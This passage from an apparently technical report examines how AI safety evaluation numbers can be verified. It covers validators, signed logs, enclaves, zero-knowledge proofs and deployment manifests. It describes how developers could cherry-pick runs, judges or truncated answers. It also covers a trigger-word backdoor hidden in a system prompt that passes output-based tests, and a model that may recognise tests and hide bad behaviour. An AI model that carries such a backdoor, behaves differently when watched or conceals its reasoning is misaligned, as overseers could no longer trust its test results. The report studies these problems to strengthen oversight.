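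The completeness result depends even more on the coalition's own software. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the collection's 635 benchmarks had automatically generated descriptions. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The median is low mostly because the software hadn't yet described most of the benchmarks, some of which may be well documented elsewhere.

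In the collection, 0.8% of safety benchmark results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The safety figure may be too low, because many of the numbers in system cards come from private tests that outsiders can't run, and most of those tests are probably missing from the collection.

The EvalEval Coalition's live site, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 combinations, and 78% of them leave out at least one applicable setup item, down from 96.5%. The coalition changed both the rule and the collection, so the drop is not evidence that reporting improved. Measuring a trend would require applying one version of the rule to both collections.

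The audit paper by Reuel and colleagues has mistakes that a validator would catch. They report 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the text, and ten interviews in some places but twelve in others. When they describe sorting the benchmarks into categories, they start with 518, add 37 to get 555, merge 15 pairs of duplicates, and end up with 635 instead of 540. None of this affects the main findings, and the most likely cause is that the collection grew while they were writing. But specialists in careful reporting made these mistakes in a paper with dozens of authors, so a laboratory's staff can hardly expect to avoid similar ones by proofreading a 200-page card the week before a launch.

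### MLPerf: checks that can block a result

Evaluation Cards only displays the gaps it finds, but MLPerf enforces its rules for testing AI hardware. Chip makers use the results in their marketing, so they have reason to bend the rules and to watch for rivals who do.

MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require every submission for running trained models to pass an automatic checker. The checker looks for errors in the logs and confirms that the test ran long enough, included enough queries and used the right random seeds. It also checks that the accuracy test covered the full dataset and that the score was high enough. Without the accuracy requirement, a company could speed up a model by making it less accurate.

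MLPerf also has compliance tests, which require extra runs. One repeats the speed test while saving a random sample of the answers, then compares them with the answers from the accuracy test. A system that gave less accurate answers during the speed test would fail. Safety testing has a similar problem if the laboratory tests one version of a model and releases another.

Companies can enter a closed or an open division. The closed division has strict rules so that buyers can make what Dell Technologies' *Measuring system performance* calls "like-to-like" comparisons. The open division has no accuracy threshold and no required compliance runs, which leaves room for unusual approaches. System cards could similarly let a laboratory still print an old score from a different setup, but in a separate row marked as not comparable.

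MLPerf uses human auditors as well as the checker. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, by Zhihan Jiang (2022), lists steps for the auditors but also lets them examine anything else they find suspicious or interesting. That freedom is valuable because a company can read the checker's code and find out exactly what it misses. The auditor's report has to include the company's responses.

### Statcheck: finding errors and raising false alarms

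Psychologists have more evidence on how often automatic checks find errors. Statcheck is a free program that reads published papers and recalculates their *p*-values. A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and a result is usually called significant if its *p*-value is below .05. Psychology papers normally print the test statistic and the sample information needed to recompute it. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 2.00, *p* = .04, for example, statcheck calculates the usual two-sided *p*-value as about .055, which means the paper has reported a nonsignificant result as significant.

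In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the papers whose results the program could read had at least one inconsistent *p*-value. One in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed whether a result was significant. These serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, which could mean that researchers check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. If AI lab staff do the same, they will miss errors that make a model look safe more often than errors that make it look dangerous.

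Thomas Schmidt objected that statcheck can't handle corrected *p*-values. If a researcher runs five tests and properly multiplies each *p*-value by five, statcheck will probably flag the results as inconsistent, but it will pass the results of a researcher who should have made the correction and didn't. In a later validation study, Nuijten and colleagues found that statcheck caught 85.3% to 100% of real inconsistencies and correctly passed 96.0% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings and on what counted as an error.

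Even at those percentages, many of statcheck's flags can be false alarms, because most results are correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results are wrong. At the low end of both ranges, statcheck would catch 85 of the errors and wrongly flag 36 correct results, so about 30% of its flags would be false alarms.

The dispute became heated in 2016, when Hartgerink posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society complained that a false alarm could damage an author's reputation and was hard to remove. The program has caused less trouble when journals use it before publication, since authors can fix an error or explain a false alarm in private. Nuijten and Wicherts later compared two journals that had added statcheck to peer review with similar journals that hadn't, and found that inconsistencies fell steeply at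 the two that had. Other reforms at those journals may have contributed, but the evidence is still better than any available for the checklists at machine learning conferences.

A validator for safety numbers should have fewer false alarms than statcheck because the claim record would specify the calculation behind each number. The validator wouldn't have to extract numbers from prose and guess which calculation produced them. If a laboratory corrected its 3.0% for the judge's mistakes and reported 1.1%, the metric definition would include the correction, and the validator would apply it too.

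### A claim record and seven rules

Here is a short claim record for the invented test. A real one would also identify the judge and list the sampling settings and the other details of the test environment.

```yaml
card_text: "Complied with 3.0% of harmful requests, down from 4.1%"
value: 3.0
unit: percent
lower_is_better: true
metric:     {rule: average of all attempts, file: metric.txt, hash: 4f1c...}
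attempts:   {planned: 1000, graded: 1000, errors: 0, excluded: 0}
scores:     {file: scores.csv, rows: 1000, hash: 9a07...}
run_log:    {held_by: outside auditor, hash: c2e8...}
tested:     {weights: 71bd..., input_filter: off, output_filter: off}
released:   {weights: 71bd..., input_filter: on, output_filter: on}
difference: "Customers also get both filters"
compared:   {record: previous-model, value: 4.1}
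```

The seven rules below were compiled for this report from the precedents in the last column. Draft A is the record above. In draft B, someone has deleted the three prompts that produced 12 of the 30 harmful answers, then updated the score, the card's text, the number of rows and the hash, but the record still lists no exclusions. In draft C, the card states that the rate fell from 9.0% to 3.0%, but the 9.0% for the previous model is the share of prompts with at least one success in five attempts.

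| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Required fields are present | Pass | Pass | Pass | Every Eval Ever's validator |
| 2. Each hash matches its file | Pass | Pass | Pass | The coalition's cross-posting program |
| 3. The scores produce the published number | Pass: 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3.0% | Pass: 18 ÷ 985 = 1.8% | Pass | Statcheck |
| 4. Graded attempts, errors and exclusions add up to the planned total | Pass | Fail: 15 attempts missing | Pass | MLPerf's full-dataset check |
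| 5. The tested model matches the released one, or the record declares the difference | Pass: filters declared | Pass | Pass | STREAM's model-version criterion |
| 6. Compared results share a metric and settings | Pass | Pass | Fail: different rules for combining attempts | MLPerf's closed division |
| 7. The card's text matches the record | Pass | Pass | Pass | The cross-posting program's conflict check |

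Draft B shows why recomputation isn't enough. The 1.8% is correct for the shortened table, and only the count of attempts shows that something is missing. The laboratory could fix the failure by declaring 15 exclusions and giving a reason. The draft would then pass with the same 1.8%, but readers could see the exclusions and decide whether the reason was good enough.

Both numbers in draft C are correct, but the whole improvement could come from the change of metric, because the same logs from the invented test give 3.0% by one rule and 9.0% by the other. To pass, the laboratory would have to recalculate the old model's score with the new rule or move that score to a row marked as not comparable.

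Rule 5 has the weakest precedent. Under STREAM, a person judges whether a report identifies the model version, and none of the validators described above compares the tested model with the released one. For a closed model, the check also depends on the laboratory's own account of the weights and filters it tested and released. Rule 2 has a similar limit when the run log is private, since only the auditor who holds the log can confirm the hash.

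Writing the rules takes some judgment. Rule 3 should allow for rounding, so that 18 ÷ 985 (1.827%) matches 1.8%. Rule 6 needs a list of the settings that have to match, and a sensible list for a refusal test might be wrong for an agent test. Rule 7 works best if the card's text takes its numbers directly from the record. If staff type them by hand, the validator has to find each number in the prose, and experience with statcheck suggests that some matches will be wrong.

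The checks take little computing power. Reuel and colleagues rebuild their entire collection, including all four signals, in under 20 minutes on a machine with four processors. It is harder to get harnesses to write the record and staff to use it. NVIDIA already does some of this work routinely. It has published its full evaluation settings with every model release since Nemotron 3 Nano, according to Chlebus in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*.

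A failure should stop publication until a person has reviewed it. The laboratory could then correct the card, declare a difference or record why the failure was a false alarm. It should publish those explanations with the record, because the rule won't achieve much if staff can quietly bypass it on launch day.

### Passing every rule and still misleading readers

The seven rules test only whether the files agree with one another, so a developer could pass them all with made-up scores. Choosing which real run to report is easier than making up scores, and harder to condemn. Suppose the laboratory runs the invented test ten times on the same prompts and publishes only the lowest rate. If the true rate is 3.0% and each run has a standard error of 0.44 points, the lowest of ten would average about 2.3%, and every row of that run would be real. The staff might not think of this as cheating, because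 there is usually some reason to prefer one run, such as a server problem that affected the others.

The choice of judge gives developers more room to select a favorable result, as Zhang's experiment with 12 judge prompts showed. A developer could try all 12, adopt the one that produced the best score and document it fully. It could also test several checkpoints, drop a category of prompts before the official run, or leave a test with bad results out of the card, in which case there would be no claim record to check.

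MLPerf's rules for testing training speed limit companies' ability to report only their best runs. Companies have to submit a set number of runs, and the score is their average without the fastest and the slowest. A laboratory could adopt the same rule for safety tests and add a field for the number of other runs it made. Outsiders would still have to trust that count unless the laboratory had committed to a test plan in advance.

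A passing record could also give readers too much confidence. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing," in which developers present well-documented results as though they came from a good test, and avoid letter grades and pass marks partly for this reason. A badge reading "7 of 7 checks passed" next to a refusal rate would create the same problem, since most readers would take it to mean that the model was safe. The laboratory would do better to link each number to its record and the validator's full report.

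## Signing the record and proving a run on secret weights or tests

A validator can't detect invented scores. Stronger evidence requires cryptography, special hardware or both. The simplest tools cost almost nothing and show who published a file and when. The most demanding tools can prove that a secret model produced a particular answer, but in 2024 they worked only for small models.

### Hash, sign and log

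For the invented test of 200 prompts, the laboratory would take three steps as soon as the run ended:

1. Hash the run log, the score table and the metric definition, and put the hashes in the claim record.
2. Sign the claim record. Because it contains the other files' hashes, one signature covers them all.
3. Enter the record's hash and the signature in a public append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones.

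These logs usually rely on a hash tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. Changing any old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had saved it would notice. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

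Software developers already have free tools for this. With Sigstore, a developer signs in with an existing account, such as a work email, and gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, so they have no long-lived secret key to guard. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. With a third tool, in-toto, whoever performs each step in a process signs a statement of what went in and what came out, and a checker confirms that each step started with the previous step's output. For a safety number, the steps could be running the test, grading the answers and calculating the rate.

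A signature shows only that the holder of a key vouches for a file. If the laboratory had made up all 1,000 rows of the score table, its signature would still be valid. But the laboratory couldn't later deny having published them or quietly replace them. When OpenAI changed its launch-day scores for GPT-6 Astra, a public log would have kept a dated fingerprint of every version.

### Committing to the plan before the run

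A hash is more useful if the laboratory publishes it before the test. The laboratory would write a plan listing the prompts, the number of attempts and runs, the judge, the rule for combining attempts, the reasons for excluding an item and the main result it will report. It would then log a hash of the plan, run the test and publish the plan. Anyone could check that the plan matched the hash and that the claim record followed the plan. If the laboratory had a good reason to change the plan, it could log an amended version and keep both. In the dispute over GPT-4 and biological weapons, a logged plan would have shown whether OpenAI chose its analysis before it saw the data.

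The laboratory needs to add a long random string to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short or predictable file and check each guess against the hash. A file containing only a percentage to one decimal place, for instance, would have just 1,001 possible values.

The laboratory can also commit to a secret test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest publishing the hash of a private benchmark, so that a developer can show, without releasing the questions, that successive models were run on the same test. They warn that such results are uninformative by themselves, because outsiders don't know the questions.

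Commitments can expose unreported runs too. If the laboratory has to log an identifier before each run starts, a reader can see when it started ten runs and reported only one. One way around this is to log twelve plans, each with a different judge prompt, and reveal only the one that gave the best score. The other eleven would still be in the log under the laboratory's name, so the laboratory should have to open every commitment by a fixed date.

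Practice runs that never enter the log are harder to stop. If the laboratory has the prompts, it can try every judge in private and then log a plan with the most lenient one. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping the prompts secret until the laboratory has logged its plan. For a test the laboratory wrote itself, commitments show only that it followed the plan in the run it logged.

### Running the test in an enclave

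An outsider who runs the whole test usually needs either the laboratory's weights or access to its servers, and each side may want to keep its secrets from the other. Both can put their secrets in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and isolates it from the operating system and the machine's owner. The processor can also sign an attestation with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract from the hardware.

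*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things to verify in an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip maker. The hash of the software in the enclave must match an approved version. The attestation must also contain a random number that the checker has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.

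Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for running safety benchmarks this way. They assume attackers may intercept, alter or fake network traffic, and that someone who controls the machine may copy its memory, roll it back to an earlier state or look for side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that reveal secrets). They leave out attacks that only make the service unavailable. The model's developer and the auditor don't need to trust each other, but both must trust the hardware vendor.

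Their system has three protocols. In each, the enclave first creates a key pair and attests to its own software and its public key. The other parties check the attestation and encrypt their files so that only that enclave can read them.

| Protocol | What goes in | What the enclave does | What the attestation links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The full model | Compresses the model | The hashes of the full and compressed models |
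| Audit | The model, and the auditor's code and test data | Runs the test in a sandbox and outputs one overall score | The hashes of the model, code and data, and the score |
| Inference | The model and a user's prompt | Stops if the model's hash isn't the audited one; otherwise answers | The model, the score, the prompt and the answer |

The sandbox prevents malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the attestation. Releasing only one overall score protects the auditor's questions and the developer's weights, but outsiders then can't recompute the score or look for suspicious patterns. The enclave could also safely release a score table, because a yes-or-no result for each of 1,000 attempts is 1,000 bits, while the weights of even a small model take up billions.

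The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
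|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor (5.80 ÷ 2.61) and 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12). Schnabl and colleagues give the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, which is actually the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of its extra cost over the ordinary processor came from needing a larger machine, at $0.38 an hour instead of $0.19.

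If each of the 1,000 answers in the invented test used 300 tokens, the test would cost about $17 in the enclave and 36 cents on the GPU. Both costs are small, but the test would take 45 hours in the enclave and 25 minutes on the GPU. A leading laboratory's model would also be far too large for this kind of enclave.

Compressing the model to fit in the enclave can change how it behaves. The Prepare protocol proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but it can't show that they behave alike. The compressed Llama scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, partly because of the compression and partly because the enclave version had a different context size. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap like that would make the audited copy look safer than the model people use.

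### GPU enclaves

Newer GPUs have their own enclave features, which remove most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one machine with the protections on and off. On NVIDIA's B200, the enclave reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% when well configured, and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in good results, but they published the unfavorable results too.

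Some of the overhead is a fixed amount for each operation that the main processor sends to the GPU, so it matters less when the GPU does more work at a time. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the overhead on NVIDIA's H200 also shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs, and its attestation software adds no measurable delay. This suits safety tests, since a harness can send hundreds of prompts at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same bottleneck in moving data between processor and GPU. Asad and Grunseid also measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, which matters because the largest models don't fit on one. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limitation.

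No leading laboratory appears to have published a safety number from an enclave run. Bicakci notes that Microsoft offers a language model service in an enclave and that Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but both are meant mainly to protect prompts and weights. Enclaves add only a few percent of computing overhead, which is no longer a good reason to avoid them. The larger obstacle is probably that a laboratory would have to move its harness, judge and tools into the enclave and get outsiders to approve the code.

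Enclaves can be broken. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that used side channels, malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work) and confusion about where data sits in memory. A laboratory that tests its model on its own machines has physical access to the hardware and the most to gain from a forged result. Using a machine in someone else's data center would be safer. The parties could also repeat the test on two vendors' enclaves, so that a forger would have to break both, but then the weights and questions would leak if either enclave failed.

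An attestation doesn't show that the test was any good. In Bicakci's system, a language model scores grant applications against a secret rubric, much as a judge model grades answers. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in a document, so the system checks for them and records the results. A tested model's answer could likewise contain text that sways the judge, and the enclave would still attest to the resulting score.

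### Proving a run without revealing the weights

An enclave requires checkers to trust a chip maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a laboratory could prove that the model with a certain weight hash gave certain answers while keeping the weights secret. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a reported metric comes from the stated model, test data and procedure.

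South and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary models. Earlier systems mostly handled one type of network. Their method has four steps:

1. Software converts the model into a long list of arithmetic steps, with a rule linking the inputs and output of each. It also creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the test normally and saves the inputs and outputs.
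3. For each output, the developer generates a proof that all the rules hold. The proof includes the hash of the secret weights.
4. The developer bundles the proofs and publishes them with the score.

If the developer had altered an answer or used different weights, at least one rule would fail, and producing a valid proof would be practically impossible.

South and colleagues describe several ways to do the last step. The developer can publish all the outputs with their proofs, which lets outsiders calculate other metrics, such as results for different groups of people. Alternatively, it can add a proof that reveals only the overall score. That would keep the 30 harmful answers in the invented test secret, but the proof would also have to cover the judge model, and outsiders couldn't examine the judge's decisions.

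In 2024, proving a language model's run took too long to be practical. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters (learned numbers), and one proof took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes. A language model needs a proof for every token it generates. At that speed, the 300,000 tokens in the invented test would take 26 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

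Proofs have since become much faster.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per proof | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

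The speeds aren't strictly comparable because the systems use different hardware and check different things. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figures for both 2026 systems come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve seems to hold the record for model size, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already introduced ZK-DeepSeek, another large language model built for such proofs. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the proving work manageable. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable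 inference prototype for MoE models* that proving a response still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating it.

FlashProve doesn't stop a laboratory from choosing or shortening the replies it reports from a safety test. Solberg points out that by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable next word after a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but doesn't check that the model sampled its words fairly. Suppose a laboratory tests a model at temperature 1 and gets a harmful answer. It could keep generating answers to the same prompt until the model refused, then prove that the refusal was genuine. A reply that has been cut short also passes the check, so a laboratory could drop the harmful second half of an answer.

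Sable closes both loopholes. It proves every token and the point where the reply stops, and it derives the random choices from a seed that depends on a number the checker supplies, so the laboratory can't keep drawing until it likes the result. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, or $64 for 1,000 answers of that length. Those 1,000 answers would take about 26 hours on one GPU and produce about 130 gigabytes of proofs.

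But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs, equivalent to 19 tests of 1,000 answers each, would reveal all the weights. Sable therefore suits open models, where proofs are least necessary because anyone with the hardware can re-run the model.

Both systems also require the laboratory to test a slightly different model. The result of ordinary rounding depends on the order of the additions, so there is no single correct output to prove. Sable replaces the usual arithmetic with whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. One converted model's most probable next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time on a standard text collection, although two other converted models scored within 1.6 points of their originals on MMLU. FlashProve's model chooses a different token from a 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions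 in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A proven refusal rate would apply to the converted model, so the laboratory should either release that version or compare its refusal rate with the original's. One benefit of fixed rounding is that a re-run with the same seed should give exactly the same text.

Methods that need less computation check less. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds because it checks only the calculations along a path through the network. Its proofs include the weights on that path, which a laboratory with a secret model may not accept. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact hashes of a model's internal activity to detect an unauthorized change to the model. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so the method would suit an auditor who already has access to them.

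It is now possible to prove a run of a simple question-and-answer test, though the proof takes a lot of computation. Agent runs are harder to prove, because proving that the model wrote a command doesn't prove what happened when the computer ran it.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

Even a perfect proof about the tested model is of little use if the laboratory deploys something else. Matching weights aren't enough, because the safeguards may differ, as they did in SecureBio's tests.

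*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider who tests the public version of a deployment and compares the answers can completely fail to detect a change. Su, Xiang and colleagues treat a deployment as six components: the model, its system prompt, its tools, the documents it can search, the supporting software, and any program that edits its answers. They record a hash of each in a file called a manifest, then change one component at a time and check who notices.

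In one experiment, a hidden instruction in the system prompt took effect only when a user's message contained a trigger word. When the trigger was present, 81% of the altered Qwen2.5-7B's answers were harmful. On the ordinary test, it made exactly the same decisions as the original, so no judge could have caught the change from that test. The change showed immediately in the manifest because the system prompt had a new hash.

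Su and colleagues also prove a general limit. Let ε be the average difference between the original and altered deployments' output probabilities on the test's prompts, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With *N* samples, any test based on outputs can be at most *N*ε more likely to flag the altered version than the original, so no number of samples helps if ε is 0. If ε is 0.00001, a test with 1,000 samples is at most one percentage point more likely to flag the altered version.

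Their claim that stronger judges are worse at spotting changes is less convincing. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of outputs from altered deployments, compared with 88.6% for simple rules, but it also accepted more outputs from the unaltered deployment. It is a small model, and it was grading answer quality. Better evidence is that when the researchers asked it to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of the original deployment's outputs and 52.6% of those produced with an altered prompt.

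A manifest doesn't detect changes to anything it doesn't list. When the researchers moved the hidden instruction to the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, every hash still matched even though 86% of triggered answers were harmful. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the answers without changing the manifest. Hashes also flag harmless edits, such as a rewording of the system prompt that doesn't change the model's decisions. A laboratory that updates its prompts often would need a rule for which changes require a new safety test.

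Someone also has to compute the hashes honestly. Su and colleagues suggest in-toto, the similar framework SLSA, or hardware attestation as stronger versions of the plain manifest. The Inference protocol in Attestable Audits goes furthest, because the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's.

South and colleagues suggest spot checks, in which a user could challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would catch it about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The provider could produce the proofs later, so users wouldn't have to wait for their answers.

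### Signed answers from an API

Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that providers sign each API response. The tester's request includes a random number and a field that asks for an attestation. The provider hashes the request and the complete response, then signs the two hashes together. If the tester marks the signature as required, the provider must report an error when it can't supply one.

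Long answers usually arrive in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. It starts with a hash based on the request and updates it for each piece:

new chain value = hash(previous chain value, hash of the new piece)

The provider signs the final value. If someone removes, reorders or alters a piece, the tester gets a different value and the signature check fails. Companies between the user and the provider can add signed receipts for any changes they make.

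Guan cites an audit that found 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. Almost 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. Signed responses would let researchers tell whether their answers came from the official provider.

A signature would also make outside test results more credible. If SecureBio published signed responses, OpenAI couldn't claim that SecureBio had invented them, and SecureBio couldn't alter them without invalidating the signatures. SecureBio could still leave some responses out, so the tester needs to commit to a plan too.

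AEX doesn't show which weights produced an answer or whether the provider added hidden instructions. A provider could include its deployment's manifest hash in each signed response so users could compare it with the one in the system card. Users would still have to trust the provider to report the correct hash, but a false one would leave signed evidence of the lie. So far, Guan has tested only a prototype with simulated services.

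Signatures, logs and commitments add little enough overhead to use for every safety number. An enclave makes most sense for the few results that decide whether a model is below a danger threshold, and zero-knowledge proofs aren't yet practical enough to require.

| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key's holder vouches for this exact file | The signer, for whether the contents are true | Almost nothing |
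| Public log | The entry existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | The operator, or observers who compare copies | Almost nothing |
| Advance commitment | The plan existed before the logged run | The laboratory, not to practice outside the log | Time to write the plan |
| Enclave | The stated model, code and data produced the score | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | 48 times the GPU price in the 2025 prototype; about 1% to 3% of throughput on a well-configured B200 |
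| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights could produce the answer; fair sampling needs a separate check | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | 70 to 95 times the computing for FlashProve |
| Manifest hashes | The listed parts of a deployment haven't changed | Whoever computes the hashes | Almost nothing |
| Signed API response | The provider gave this answer to this request | The provider, for which model it ran | A small change to the API |

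## Showing outside reviewers what cannot be published

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a secret model produced a score, but someone still has to judge whether the score supports the laboratory's conclusion. That often means reading evidence the laboratory won't publish. The laboratory can publish each piece of evidence, share it with trusted outsiders or keep it private.

### Publish, share or keep private

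The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers for biological tests. The Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, drew the tiers from discussions among its members and outside experts. The table lists the main tier placements and the arguments for and against them.

| Evidence | Tier | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations | Public | Outsiders can judge the result and build on it | A finding can confirm that a threat is real |
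| A sample question without dangerous details | Public | Readers see what the test involves | It may draw attention to a dangerous idea |
| Name of the tested model | Usually public | Others can repeat the test | It can point attackers to a vulnerable model |
| Full description of the threat | Trusted experts | Specialists can find flaws in it | Other researchers can't |
| Scaffolds and fine-tuning used to raise the score | Trusted experts | Details could help people misuse the model | Outsiders can't tell how hard the testers tried |
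| Specific weaknesses in a model | Private | Attackers could use them | Other developers may have the same weakness |
| Training data and private question sets | Private | Publication could aid misuse or spoil the test | Few people can look for errors |

In the third tier, "private", the evaluator or a government agency may see the evidence as well as the developer. The Forum suggests disclosing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

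The placement of scaffolding and fine-tuning details is the most doubtful. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish them, but the group didn't reach a consensus. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach. Readers would learn something about the effort involved, but GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the exact scaffold.

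The right tier can also depend on the result. The Forum reports an argument that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide and the public needs to be able to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. The argument seems right, and it would put most of the evidence for reassuring safety numbers in the public tier.

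A developer that chooses a tier for evidence after seeing the result can label embarrassing details as hazardous. To prevent suspicion that it has done so, the developer could record the planned tier for each piece of evidence in the test plan it logs beforehand, along with the results that would change that tier.

For the invented test of 200 harmful prompts, the laboratory could publish the metric definition, the claim record and the table of scores. It could show the prompts to trusted experts and the 30 harmful answers only to an auditor.

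### The 2025 pilot

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example of this. In a risk report, a company argues that its models pose an acceptable level of risk, drawing on many of the same tests as a system card. In the first one METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

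For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen.

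One answer on that list turned out to be doubtful. If developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, it may learn to leave them out, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A validator would have accepted the first answer because the field was filled in and nothing contradicted it.

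METR still had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

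Anthropic made small redactions about how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its model generations differ and the state of its internal research. It marked each redaction in the public text and asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, the reasons given, the balance with the public interest, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable. At its suggestion, Anthropic added a description of the redacted evidence on the differences between models.

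An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. These fixes are a strong argument for review before publication, although readers of the final report can't see most of the problems in the drafts.

### When a model recognizes the test

Two of the three remaining significant issues were about whether Opus 4 could hide bad behavior. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognizing a test might be a simple task, which the model could learn in training and do without writing anything about it. If so, Anthropic's alignment tests might show only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

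Suppose that in the invented test the model recognized some attempts as tests and never gave harmful help in those. The 3.0% rate would then come entirely from the other attempts:

rate when the model doesn't recognize the test = 3.0% ÷ (1 − share recognized)

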